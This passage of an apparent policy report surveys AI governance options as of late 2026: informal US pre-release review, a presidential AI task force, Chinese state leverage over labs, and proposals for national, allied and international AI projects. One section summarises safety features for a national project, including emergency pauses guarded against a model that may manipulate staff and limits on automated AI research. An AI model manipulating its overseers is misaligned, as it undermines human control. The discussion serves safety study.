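Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, but will find it much harder to judge how good the auditor is. Each company hires its own, as companies do for their financial accounts, but American law regulates financial auditors and requires listed companies to publish the results. The accord has no comparable regulator, so two auditors could apply quite different standards to similar models.

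The promises could still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives its customers, so a signatory that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord would risk FTC action. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the commitments binding. Until it does, a company can probably avoid trouble with the FTC by announcing that it has stopped complying.

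### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's AI policy. Jay Clayton chairs it. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the FTC, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the defence official who attacked Anthropic's chief executive earlier in the year. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

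The task force has 120 days to report. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from 15 October, when the task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter, so the report is due around 12 February 2027. It is to cover security risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that excessive regulation might do. Under the charter, the task force will reportedly also consider whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards (Hindustan Times).

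Michael's job is to build a system for laboratories to give early warning of such incidents. The task force's leaders told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites. The group's recommendations will not bind anyone unless Trump, an agency or Congress acts on them. Its leaders do, however, have powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's agency can investigate a company, and Michael's department can decline to buy from one.

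Clayton points to the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator he once ran, as models for managing AI risk. Both agencies can give orders because Congress passed laws that let them. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the task force for lacking that kind of legal backing.

The Democrats' victory in November slightly improved the chances of a law. They will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. A bill normally needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, so they would need four Republicans. To override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican House members. 80,000 Hours, which favours strict rules, thinks compulsory incident reporting might win that much support. A compulsory licence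 for new models seems much less likely to.

### How China directs private laboratories

Chinese law already requires a kind of clearance that the June order rules out. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the Chinese public an AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to assess the service's security and register the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under technical guidance from 2024, the company should test the model on at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. Many of the questions are political, so registration gives the state a lot of control over the opinions a chatbot expresses. It is less suited to finding out whether a model can help a hacker. Companies do not have to register models they use only for their own research.

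The Communist Party also operates inside companies. Its constitution calls for a party organisation in any firm with three or more party members, and company law obliges firms to support the organisation's activities. In a state-owned company, the party committee considers major decisions before the board does. A party committee in a private laboratory normally has no such formal role, but it gives officials a way to learn what the laboratory is doing and to tell its managers what they want.

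State-backed investors have taken small shareholdings with special rights in some private companies. In 2021 one such investor bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes Doubao, a popular AI assistant. It paid about 2 million yuan, or roughly $300,000, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The other two can outvote this director, but they know that the appointee represents a state-backed investor. The best-known shareholdings of this kind are in large internet platforms that distribute news and video. Such shareholdings are probably less important for AI start-ups.

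Beijing has more influence over start-ups through their need for money and chips. In January 2025 state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. That is less than a tenth of what Anthropic raised in November 2026, but Chinese laboratories have fewer rich private investors to turn to. State money does not always bring control, however. When the state-owned companies China Mobile and China Telecom invested in DeepSeek, its founder kept more than two-thirds of the company.

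The Chinese state probably has more influence over laboratories through compute. According to The Cairo Review, the government agency that oversees China's central state-owned companies has pushed them to invest more in computing. The current five-year plan calls for the government to buy computing services, evaluate models, and monitor and allocate computing power across the country. American export controls have made the best chips scarce in China. A Chinese laboratory that fell out of favour with officials might therefore struggle to find enough compute elsewhere, while an American one could more easily sign a contract with another cloud company.

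Government contracts are a gentler form of influence. Officials can use their choice of which models ministries and state companies buy to reward a laboratory that follows their priorities and to set technical standards that others adopt. None of this obliges a company to obey a particular instruction, but a company that depends on the state for customers and computing power will usually follow the state's priorities without being told to.

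### Why Beijing might hold back

A government with this many forms of influence has little need to seize a laboratory, and seizing one might drive away its engineers, commercial customers and research partners abroad. The Cairo Review finds signs that Beijing understands this. Chinese policy documents stress attracting talent, reforming pay and supporting private firms, and a 2025 law reaffirmed the private sector's place in the economy. State ownership might also put off foreign businesses that use Chinese open-weight models to avoid depending on any government.

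Five developments might make Beijing reconsider, in The Cairo Review's judgment:

- A laboratory becomes strategically indispensable but resists the state's guidance, especially on military or security work.
- A model causes a serious safety or political incident, such as a major cyberattack or widespread unrest.
- War, a crisis over Taiwan or new sanctions threaten China's access to compute.
- American or allied laboratories cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on companies whose incentives do not match the state's.
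- Leading laboratories use foreign data centres or foreign capital in ways that put them beyond Beijing's control.

Even then, The Cairo Review expects Beijing to begin with tighter licensing, compulsory government access to models, control over compute and direct instructions, and to take over a company only if these failed. This is one analyst's reading of a secretive government, and no leading Chinese laboratory has yet tested it by openly defying the state. But it fits the state's incentives, since taking over a laboratory would also make the state responsible for its losses.

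China could gradually burden its laboratories with so much supervision that they stop producing good research. The United States could instead leave its laboratories alone until a crisis and then intervene hastily, on doubtful legal grounds. The June order against Anthropic looks like a small example of this mistake.

### Pressure that nobody can appeal

Many critics of the American approach object to its informality. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, also thinks the country has had an informal licensing system since Mythos, without consistent rules or clear limits on the state's power. A company can challenge an order in court, but if it gives in to a request, a judge has no decision to review. Officials could hold back a model because its maker had annoyed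 the president, and that motive would be difficult to prove.

People who disagree about regulation share this complaint. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants less of it, called the August scheme a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies can read it.

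The government has a reasonable case for some secrecy and some haste. If it published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn which weaknesses worried the NSA. A new model may also arrive before Congress has scheduled a hearing. This justifies hiding the test questions, but not hiding which companies are covered, who makes the decision, how long it may take or how to contest it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill Trahan sponsors, would give oversight to a civilian agency. The NSA could still run the classified tests, while that agency issued a decision that a company could appeal.

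Informality may also weaken Washington's control. The Cairo Review suggests that it might drive foreign customers to Chinese open-weight models. If it does, Washington will have no control over the models those customers use.

### Influence running the other way

A government that works closely with a few companies may end up doing what those companies want. According to Nolan's source, only a handful of companies were present when officials went through the August scheme. Smaller laboratories fear that customers will prefer models that seem to have the government's approval, which open-weight developers may be unable to get. The government also depends on the laboratories for expertise. During the review of GPT-5.6, the people explaining the model to officials worked for the company that wanted to sell it.

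The change from 90 days to 30 is also suggestive. If some companies wanted 14, they got about four-fifths of the reduction they had asked for. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules on the same day as the order, and that Sam Altman met congressional leaders that week. It is not improper for a company to propose laws that would apply to it, but few of the people those laws are meant to protect can meet congressional leaders.

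Still, the companies have not always got their way. OpenAI had to accept a launch process that it openly disliked, and Anthropic had two products taken off the market against its will. Officials may also have had their own reasons for shortening the review, since American firms could have lost most of their lead over the best open models during a 90-day delay. Better evidence of capture would be a rule that big laboratories could easily afford to follow and newcomers could not, with no safety benefit to justify the difference. Outsiders can't check whether the scheme contains such a rule while it remains secret.

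### How each country reads the other

American and Chinese officials may see their own controls as precautions and the other side's as preparations for war. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts concluded from the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, and from the presence of the company's engineers at the NSA, that Washington would not let a private company's values limit its use of AI and that American laboratories were becoming part of the national security system. American analysts often treat Chinese laboratories as effectively nationalised. If each government responds by drawing its own laboratories closer to the state, it will give the other more evidence for its suspicions.

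These suspicions are partly justified. The NSA attacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so its hacking tests show which models are most dangerous and which would make the best weapons. The agency was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The Cairo Review says there is no evidence that Chinese laboratories are deeply involved in their country's military industry, although a senior American official claimed in 2025 that DeepSeek was helping the Chinese military. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and an army could use them without the company's help.

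A private company selling hacking tools to an intelligence agency would alarm a rival government too, so this danger doesn't show that governments should leave the laboratories alone. It does strengthen the case for controls whose purpose a foreign government can check. The Cairo Review suggests narrow talks between Washington and Beijing about reporting incidents, communicating in a crisis and giving notice before releasing models with dangerous cyber or biological abilities. Advance notice would be hard to arrange while Washington keeps secret the threshold at which it considers a model dangerous.

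## State ownership and a single national project

A government that directs private laboratories can hold back a model, but it has to bargain for any work it wants done. If it owned a laboratory, it could choose the research, keep the results secret and run the finished models itself. People support state ownership for different reasons. Some think a technology this important to the military needs state secrecy and command. Others think power on this scale has to be accountable to voters. Still others expect the laboratories to go bankrupt and want the state to take over what is left.

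Many proposals for state ownership involve a centralised project, which would gather a country's most advanced AI development into one organisation under government direction. State ownership doesn't require a single organisation. The US government, for example, owns two laboratories that design nuclear weapons, Los Alamos and Livermore, and it founded Livermore in 1952 partly to give Los Alamos a competitor. A government could also run a single project through contracts with private companies without owning any of them.

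### The security case

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay about the future of AI. He expected AI systems to be doing AI research by about 2027 and to become far more capable than people soon afterwards. He thought a country that built such systems even a few months before its rivals might gain a decisive military advantage. He also thought that start-ups could not protect such a system from Chinese spies or be trusted to command it, and that the US government would eventually step in. *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders*, published by Faster, Please!, describes the result he envisaged as a government-organised consortium that laboratories and cloud companies would join voluntarily.

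The worry about spies has some expert support. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* argues that the US Constitution permits a form of nationalisation, and may require it if a privately controlled AI could wage war on its own.

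In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI first. The commission asked for less state ownership than that name suggests. Its detailed proposals were long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and priority for their supplies.

Defence contracting shows why a state may not need to own an AI laboratory. Private investors own Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, yet both companies build secret aircraft for the US Air Force with vetted staff on guarded sites. Contracts and security rules can provide much of the secrecy and obedience to orders that a state might want. Ownership would matter mainly if the company refused the work or tried to sell the results elsewhere.

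Concern for national security can also lead to proposals other than a single project. *National Security Case for AI* (2024), a paper from Vanderbilt University, argues that relying on a few unregulated private champions is a security risk. It proposes that the state own and operate some cloud infrastructure, data and model development, and regulate private AI companies like utilities so that they keep competing.

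### The democratic case

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. He attacks a bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress. By his account, it would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission for smaller disasters, which seems unfair, since other laws would still apply to those. But he reasonably objects that a company is helping to choose the threshold for its own products.

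Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, argues that the owners of nationalised AI companies should get nothing, since the question is one of sovereignty and the people have to win. He was replying to readers who thought he wanted a bailout, because France had paid owners heavily when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. A year earlier, in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, he noted that AI executives call their technology vital to national security when they want public money. If they are right, he argued, it is too important to leave with a handful of billionaires.

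Ackerman's method fits awkwardly with his aim. He would use a president's emergency powers over industry and give the military operational control of the data centres. Voters can replace a president every four years, but they would know little about what the military was doing with the models. Ackerman hopes to convert the industry to civilian purposes afterwards and admits he has no full programme for this.

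Other writers on the left have noticed the same gap. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that elites could keep control of a publicly owned industry, and says workers whose jobs are at risk may be its largest stakeholders. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) rejects nationalisation altogether, arguing that AI is a means of making labour cheaper whoever owns it.

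Charles Jennings, who once worked in a commercial AI laboratory, has moved away from state ownership. His 2023 essay, reprinted in Portside's *There's Only One Way To Control AI*, called for federal ownership. By June 2026, according to Ufberg's *What AI nationalization could really look like*, he wanted experts to approve the most powerful models before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Companies would still own and sell the models. If licensing by a public body makes the companies answer to voters, democratic accountability does not require nationalisation. Ackerman would probably reply that companies this rich will get the licensing law they want.

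### The rescue case

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued that the government should turn the two companies into public agencies, but only if investors gave up on them. Executives and investors would get no generous payouts. Schneier and Sanders thought the companies might never make lasting profits, because a new model costs a great deal to train and loses its value within months. The best models also behave much alike, which keeps prices down, and free ones are only a few months behind. Yet many people find the products useful and would miss them.

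Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues from the 2008 bank rescues that taxpayers should own the AI industry if they bail it out.

Waiting for a collapse would make nationalisation much cheaper. In November 2026 investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at a combined $2.35 trillion or so, nearly twelve times the $200 billion research budget that Schneier and Sanders say Congress manages. Bankruptcy could also free a laboratory from many of its contracts for computing power. But no collapse has happened, and Schneier and Sanders admitted they did not know when the bubble might burst. Anthropic's share sale succeeded three months after their essay appeared.

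Their argument also has a weakness. If investors abandoned the laboratories because free models were nearly as good, the public could use those models too. The government would then mainly be rescuing a group of skilled people, who could leave.

### How a state laboratory could run

Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. One part would become a national laboratory, overseen by Congress, that does research and develops products. The other would run the data centres as a public utility, like an electricity or water company. Local or regional bodies would own them, and regulators would set charges high enough to pay for new equipment but low enough to protect users. The models would be open and carry no advertising, and the laboratory would train them only on properly licensed data. With no competitors to outdo, it could also do fewer large training runs.

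In their June essay *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) preferred publicly run AI to the senator's share fund because they thought public AI was more likely to change how private companies behave.

Outside organisations run 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. Under this government-owned, contractor-operated model, the government owns the land, buildings and equipment, sets the mission, and pays the costs plus a fee. The contractor, often a group of universities and companies, hires the staff and manages the daily work. If the contractor does badly, the government can replace it without closing the laboratory. Los Alamos got a new contractor in 2018 after repeated safety problems, and most of the staff stayed.

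In an AI laboratory of this kind, the state would own the weights and data centres, and a nonprofit or university would employ the researchers. The contract, or preferably a law, would have to assign release authority, which the contractor and the department could otherwise both claim.

Separating research from computing would also make it harder to divide chips between training and customers. Training a frontier model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, and customers want those chips too. A private laboratory can decide within one company how to divide them. The research laboratory Schneier and Sanders propose would have to compete with paying users for chips, or Congress would have to reserve some for it.

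### A design for one national project

Hastings-Woodhouse starts by assuming that the US government has already gathered AGI development into one project under its direct control. The paper draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance and examines how to make such a project less dangerous. It takes no position on whether the project is likely or wise.

The project's leaders should keep estimating the difficulty of alignment, which is getting AI systems to behave as people intend even when the systems are more intelligent than people. They should remain able to abandon the race if alignment looks too hard. They should also plan for what happens after AGI, including how to use an advantage without violence or threats to other countries' sovereignty. Hastings-Woodhouse then recommends seven safety features.

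| Feature | What the project would do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Report on models at regular intervals, after set increases in compute, and whenever a listed ability appears | Dangerous abilities can appear suddenly, before release |
| Pauses | Let any member of the technical staff stop a training run | Staff working on a model will probably see danger first |
| Board | Give civilian technical experts legal power to refuse training or internal use | Project leaders may accept too much risk |
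| Audit and risk monitoring | Have one team inspect safety work and another estimate the chance of catastrophe | People managing a risk may misjudge it |
| Crisis planning | Have a separate body follow rivals' progress and prepare for emergencies | Builders might exaggerate rivals' progress to justify speed |
| Verification | Have a national laboratory develop ways to check compliance with treaties | Rivals will not trust an agreement they cannot check |
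| Automated research | Limit the authority of AI researchers and how much they speed up the work | People may be unable to review it fast enough |

A member of staff would request an emergency pause from one designated person, whom the project would keep away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member would have to justify the pause within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. Toyota similarly lets anyone on its production lines stop them. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse this power, but thinks requiring senior approval would limit the damage.

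Ordinary decisions would go through checkpoints: before training, after the main training run, before internal use, and before a model received any new permissions. At each one, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe enough. Work would stop unless a supermajority of the board agreed, which would put the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed.

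The board's membership would resemble that of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five experts, with at most three from one party. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. That board can only make recommendations about nuclear weapons sites. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to make the AI board's decisions binding but limit them to technical safety, leaving strategy to others.

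One clear advantage of a single project in this design is that it can set the same limits for all frontier work in the country without the risk that a less careful domestic competitor will overtake it. It would still have foreign competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse also concedes that nobody yet knows how to write an adequate safety case for models much more powerful than today's, so obeying the rules would in effect delay AGI.

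Letting a few experts stop the project, perhaps for years, is hard to reconcile with the security case for it. A president who created the project to beat China would have to accept their decision. Congress could protect the experts from dismissal, but that protection might prove as weak as the commissioners' protection in Senator Sanders's bill.

### The atomic monopoly and its partial end

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual model for a national AI project. The US Army took charge of it in 1942, spent about $2 billion and employed more than 120,000 people at its peak. The government owned the plants, but companies and universities ran most of them. DuPont, for example, built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford for a fee of one dollar. The project tested its first bomb in July 1945.

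Secrecy did not stop Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, from giving the Manhattan Project's bomb design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several of the scientists later blamed the project's haste on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. The project accepted a small risk that its first test would ignite the atmosphere. An AI project that similarly overestimated China's progress could accept larger risks.

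The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 replaced Army control with a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave the government sole ownership of material for nuclear bombs and the plants that produced it in quantity. The law made most information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, and banned patents on the weapons. OODA Loop recounts that the commission took over the wartime plants, laboratories, equipment and personnel.

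Government ownership suited making weapons better than generating electricity. Companies had little reason to invest in nuclear power when they could not own the reactors, and by the early 1950s Britain and the Soviet Union were building nuclear power stations. President Eisenhower also wanted to share peaceful nuclear technology with friendly countries. In 1954 Congress let private companies own and run reactors under licence. The government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964, and it still owns the main weapons plants.

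The Hill's *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation* treats this kind of history as a warning against nationalization, and it is right about civilian nuclear power. But the 1954 law ended only part of the government's monopoly. Supporters of a national AI project could propose the same compromise, keeping military work in public hands and licensing the rest.

That division would be much harder to make with AI. A nuclear power station and a bomb factory are different buildings, and inspectors can measure how enriched their uranium is, but the same AI model that fixes a company's software can find weaknesses in an enemy's. In 1946 the government had also paid for almost everything it monopolised, and there were no customers to cut off, whereas frontier AI laboratories belong to private investors and serve customers all over the world.

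A stolen AI model would also be useful much sooner than a stolen bomb design. Soviet scientists had Klaus Fuchs's information about the bomb in 1945 but still needed years to produce the plutonium. A thief with a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. Even without theft, open-weight models might soon end a secret national project's monopoly.

### Electricity from the Tennessee Valley

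The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal company that has sold electricity in the American South since 1933, is a better precedent for the rescue case. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* traces it to the First World War, when the government began building a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, to make ingredients for explosives. In 1921 the carmaker Henry Ford bid about $5 million for the factories, which had cost many times as much, and sought a lease on the dam. He promised cheap fertiliser and a city with a million jobs. Congress did not accept, and the TVA later took over the site.

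The TVA carried electricity to farms and towns that private companies had neglected. Its low prices let customers elsewhere compare their own bills, and many private companies cut their rates. Those companies complained that the comparison was unfair because the TVA had cheap public capital. The complaint had merit, but the threat of public competition still helped the companies' customers.

Kim wants a similar public role in computing, power and data. The comparison fits computing fairly well. A publicly owned data centre could run open-weight models at cost, which would show whether private companies were overcharging. The government would not have to buy a laboratory to do this, and many countries already have public supercomputers.

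The economics differ in two ways, however. First, electricity distribution is a natural local monopoly because a second set of power lines along a street is wasteful, whereas users can send requests to data centres almost anywhere. Second, the dam at Muscle Shoals has produced power for a century, while AI chips go out of date in a few years. A public computing company that borrowed as if its equipment would last for decades could end up with obsolete chips and a large debt.

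The comparison with electricity works least well for the models themselves, because a model's owner can influence its answers, while electricity is the same whoever generates it. A government that supplied everyone's AI models would have far more power over its citizens than one that supplied their electricity.

### Speed and pay

Critics expect officials to ruin a laboratory by slowing it down. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, told Ufberg that outright ownership was implausible, partly because the government would probably damage what it wanted to control. Supporters can cite the Manhattan Project, which was extremely fast, but it had a wartime budget and one well-defined product. A general-purpose model has millions of users with different needs, so a state laboratory might find it harder to know what to build next.

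Schneier and Sanders can answer that speed is not the goal, since they dismiss AGI as fanciful and want the laboratories to work on useful products. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts delay for the sake of safety. Neither answer helps people who want a national project in order to reach AGI before China.

Pay is a more practical problem, because the main federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, while leading AI researchers can earn millions. Schneier and Sanders would pay staff at civil service rates and let those who are dissatisfied go elsewhere. This might work if the whole industry had collapsed, but if only OpenAI and Anthropic failed, Google and Meta could hire their best people within weeks.

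The contractor model would help somewhat with pay, because most national laboratory employees are outside the civil service. Federal rules still cap the salary that the government will reimburse, at about $650,000 in the mid-2020s, though agencies can make exceptions for scientists. Congress could therefore pay AI researchers well, but it might struggle to justify to voters a publicly funded salary ten times the president's.

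### Political misuse

OECD reports cited by the R Street Institute found that politicians interfere in state-owned companies and use some of them for patronage. President Trump interfered in the Tennessee Valley Authority in 2020, when he dismissed its chairman and another director over a plan to outsource technology jobs, and the company dropped the plan. Many people would approve of that result, but a president could use the same power to change a publicly owned AI model's answers about an election.

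Supporters reply that someone will always have this power, and that a president faces elections, courts and Congress while a chief executive does not. Sam Altman seemed partly to agree in March 2026, when, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, he said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely. But a president, unlike a chief executive, also commands police, prosecutors and soldiers. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends preparing for an attempted coup by people inside the project, but leaves the wider problem of concentrated power for others to solve.

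Public ownership can also weaken safety regulation. Kalash, in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, warns against making the government a shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once. At a state laboratory, it would also be the operator. At Hanford, for example, the government owned the plutonium plants, set their safety rules and kept their records secret, and it released radioactive material for years without telling nearby residents. Cleaning up the site will cost hundreds of billions of dollars. An outside regulator with access to secret work and power over the laboratory might prevent something similar with AI, but the nuclear weapons plants never had one with full authority.

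### Customers and commercial uses

A secret national project might release little to the public. Aschenbrenner expected civilian uses to follow later, as they did with nuclear power. The first full-scale American nuclear power station opened in 1957, eleven years after the state monopoly began, though some of that delay would have occurred under any owner. AI is already in everyday use, so a takeover would interrupt existing services as well as delay new ones.

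The government could reduce the loss by taking only the newest models and leaving older ones on sale. Customers would then be behind the newest models by however long officials kept each one secret. If the delay was more than a few months, many would probably switch to Chinese open-weight models, and American companies would lose the income that pays for their data centres. Taxpayers would have to make up the difference.

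Schneier and Sanders avoid most of this problem because the public laboratories they propose would exist to serve customers. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories. These have produced useful open models, especially for languages that large companies neglect, but the models are much smaller than the best private ones. The largest version of Switzerland's Apertus, released in 2025, has 70 billion weights, while the largest open-weight models have more than a trillion. A state that wanted to match the best private models would have to spend far more every year, even when voters cared more about other services, such as hospitals.

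## Ownership shared between countries, and the choices of countries without a leading laboratory

Several governments could together fund a laboratory that would strain the budget of any one of them. But most supporters of joint ownership are more concerned with who holds the power. They think no single company or country should own the most capable systems, because the owner's mistakes or abuses could harm people everywhere, most of whom have no say in who the owner is.

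Joint owners also have a selfish reason to insist on checks, since each fears what the others might do with sole control. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the Oxford research organisation Forethought, argues that this makes a coalition of democracies less likely to turn authoritarian than one democracy acting alone. A coalition that pooled its chips and researchers might also get far enough ahead of its rivals to pause work for a few months if something looked dangerous.

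### An allied partnership led by the United States

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international inspectorate and a treaty under which only countries that accept inspection may import the best chips, both modelled on institutions for nuclear control. Belfield also proposes a joint project, led by the US government, to train the most capable models. The other members would be allies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Australia and EU countries, along with the main AI, chip and cloud companies.

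Governments and companies would first agree on funding and private partners for a pilot, and then both would invest. They would buy the next generation of chips together and build a cluster, probably in the United States. If the pilot succeeded, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually only to the project. Private laboratories would then have to join or use smaller models.

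Belfield's closest precedent is the F-35 fighter aircraft, which Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies. Each partner country belongs to one of three tiers, depending partly on how much it pays, and its tier affects how much technology it receives and how soon it gets aircraft. Belfield admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

Members could decide by consensus, by one vote each, or by votes weighted by financial contribution, as at the International Monetary Fund. Belfield thinks each rule could cause deadlock or leave the United States outvoted, and so expects the US government to make the decisions after informing or consulting the other members.

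Belfield ranks this partnership against a private project and a national one on seven criteria, with 1 as the best.

| Criterion | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: people widely accept it as fair, and it spreads the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: it tests models rigorously before using them | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial: it avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
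| Peaceful: it is unlikely to provoke a conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse by its owner | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied project ranks first on five of the seven criteria but last on feasibility, which could outweigh all the rest. These rankings are one researcher's judgments.

The voting arrangement also weakens the case for those first places. Belfield expects an allied project to be safer and harder to misuse partly because several parties would take part in decisions. If Washington has the final say, the allies can only object or leave. An ally that left might get little back, because the cluster would be in the United States under American guard. Its best leverage would be over future chips, which depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Belfield considers whether the allies could use these to build a rival project without the United States, but doubts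 that the East Asian members would risk losing American military protection.

### A research laboratory like CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for a joint scientific project. Twelve countries founded it in the 1950s, when particle accelerators were becoming too expensive for most of them to build alone. Its convention, published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1960), gives every member one vote on the governing council, however much it pays. A country that falls more than two years behind with its payments normally loses its vote.

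Some members can also run additional research programmes that others do not join. Two-thirds of all members must approve such a programme, according to the text in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1953), but normally only the countries that help to pay for it vote on how to run it. This partly answers the objection that joint projects decide too slowly, because a reluctant minority cannot stop the rest.

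Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* says CERN has succeeded because a treaty guarantees its funding for decades, each country sends one scientific and one political delegate to its council, and concentrating the work in one place brings together enough people and equipment for very hard problems.

CERN has also never had to decide who may use something dangerous. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* sets it up for research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", and CERN publishes its results and does no military work. A laboratory with a model that could be used to attack power stations could hardly publish everything. The United States would also be unlikely to supply most of the chips in return for one vote in twelve.

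The model is better suited to research on making AI reliable than to ownership of the most capable systems, and recent European proposals mostly aim at that research. *Building CERN for AI*, a paper from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes an institution that would start with European countries and Canada. Two expert boards would advise it, and the member countries would keep final control. The paper proposes a budget of €35 billion, or roughly $40 billion, over three years. By comparison, Anthropic raised $65 billion in one funding round in May 2026.

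France, Germany and the European Commission have planned a public-private nonprofit laboratory. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* urged them not to run it by consensus and gave early 2026 as the launch date. Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to bring together experts in "frontier AI"* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Commission was inviting applications to a forum that would map Europe's existing efforts, which suggests that Europe was still at an early stage.

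### A monopoly on dangerous work, like the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, asked the United Nations to create an authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. Countries could do harmless work under licence. The American officials and scientists behind the idea thought inspectors could not reliably catch a government misusing its own plants, so no government should own any.

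Each permanent member of the UN Security Council can normally veto its decisions. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a government that broke the agreement. The Soviet Union, which was already working on its own bomb, refused to give up its veto. It also wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, whereas Baruch's plan let Washington keep them until the controls were working. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission backed the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

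An AI version of Baruch's plan would give an international body the sole right to train models above some level of danger. In one respect this would be easier to enforce than the original, because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of equipment under international nuclear export controls. But countries would again disagree over timing. The leading country would have to give up its lead before it could be sure that others had stopped, and the others would have to stop while it was still ahead.

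Forethought concedes that a UN project would be more legitimate than an allied one and more likely to include China. It still prefers the allied project, because a UN one could stall in the Security Council and would require more concessions to authoritarian governments.

### A jointly owned operator like Intelsat

Intelsat, which the United States and its allies set up in 1964, owned the first worldwide system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains how Intelsat gave the United States most of the votes without letting it decide everything. Votes depended on how much each country used the system, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%.

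That was enough to block any proposal, but fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. For budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not prevent it if everyone else wanted it. In practice most decisions were unanimous.

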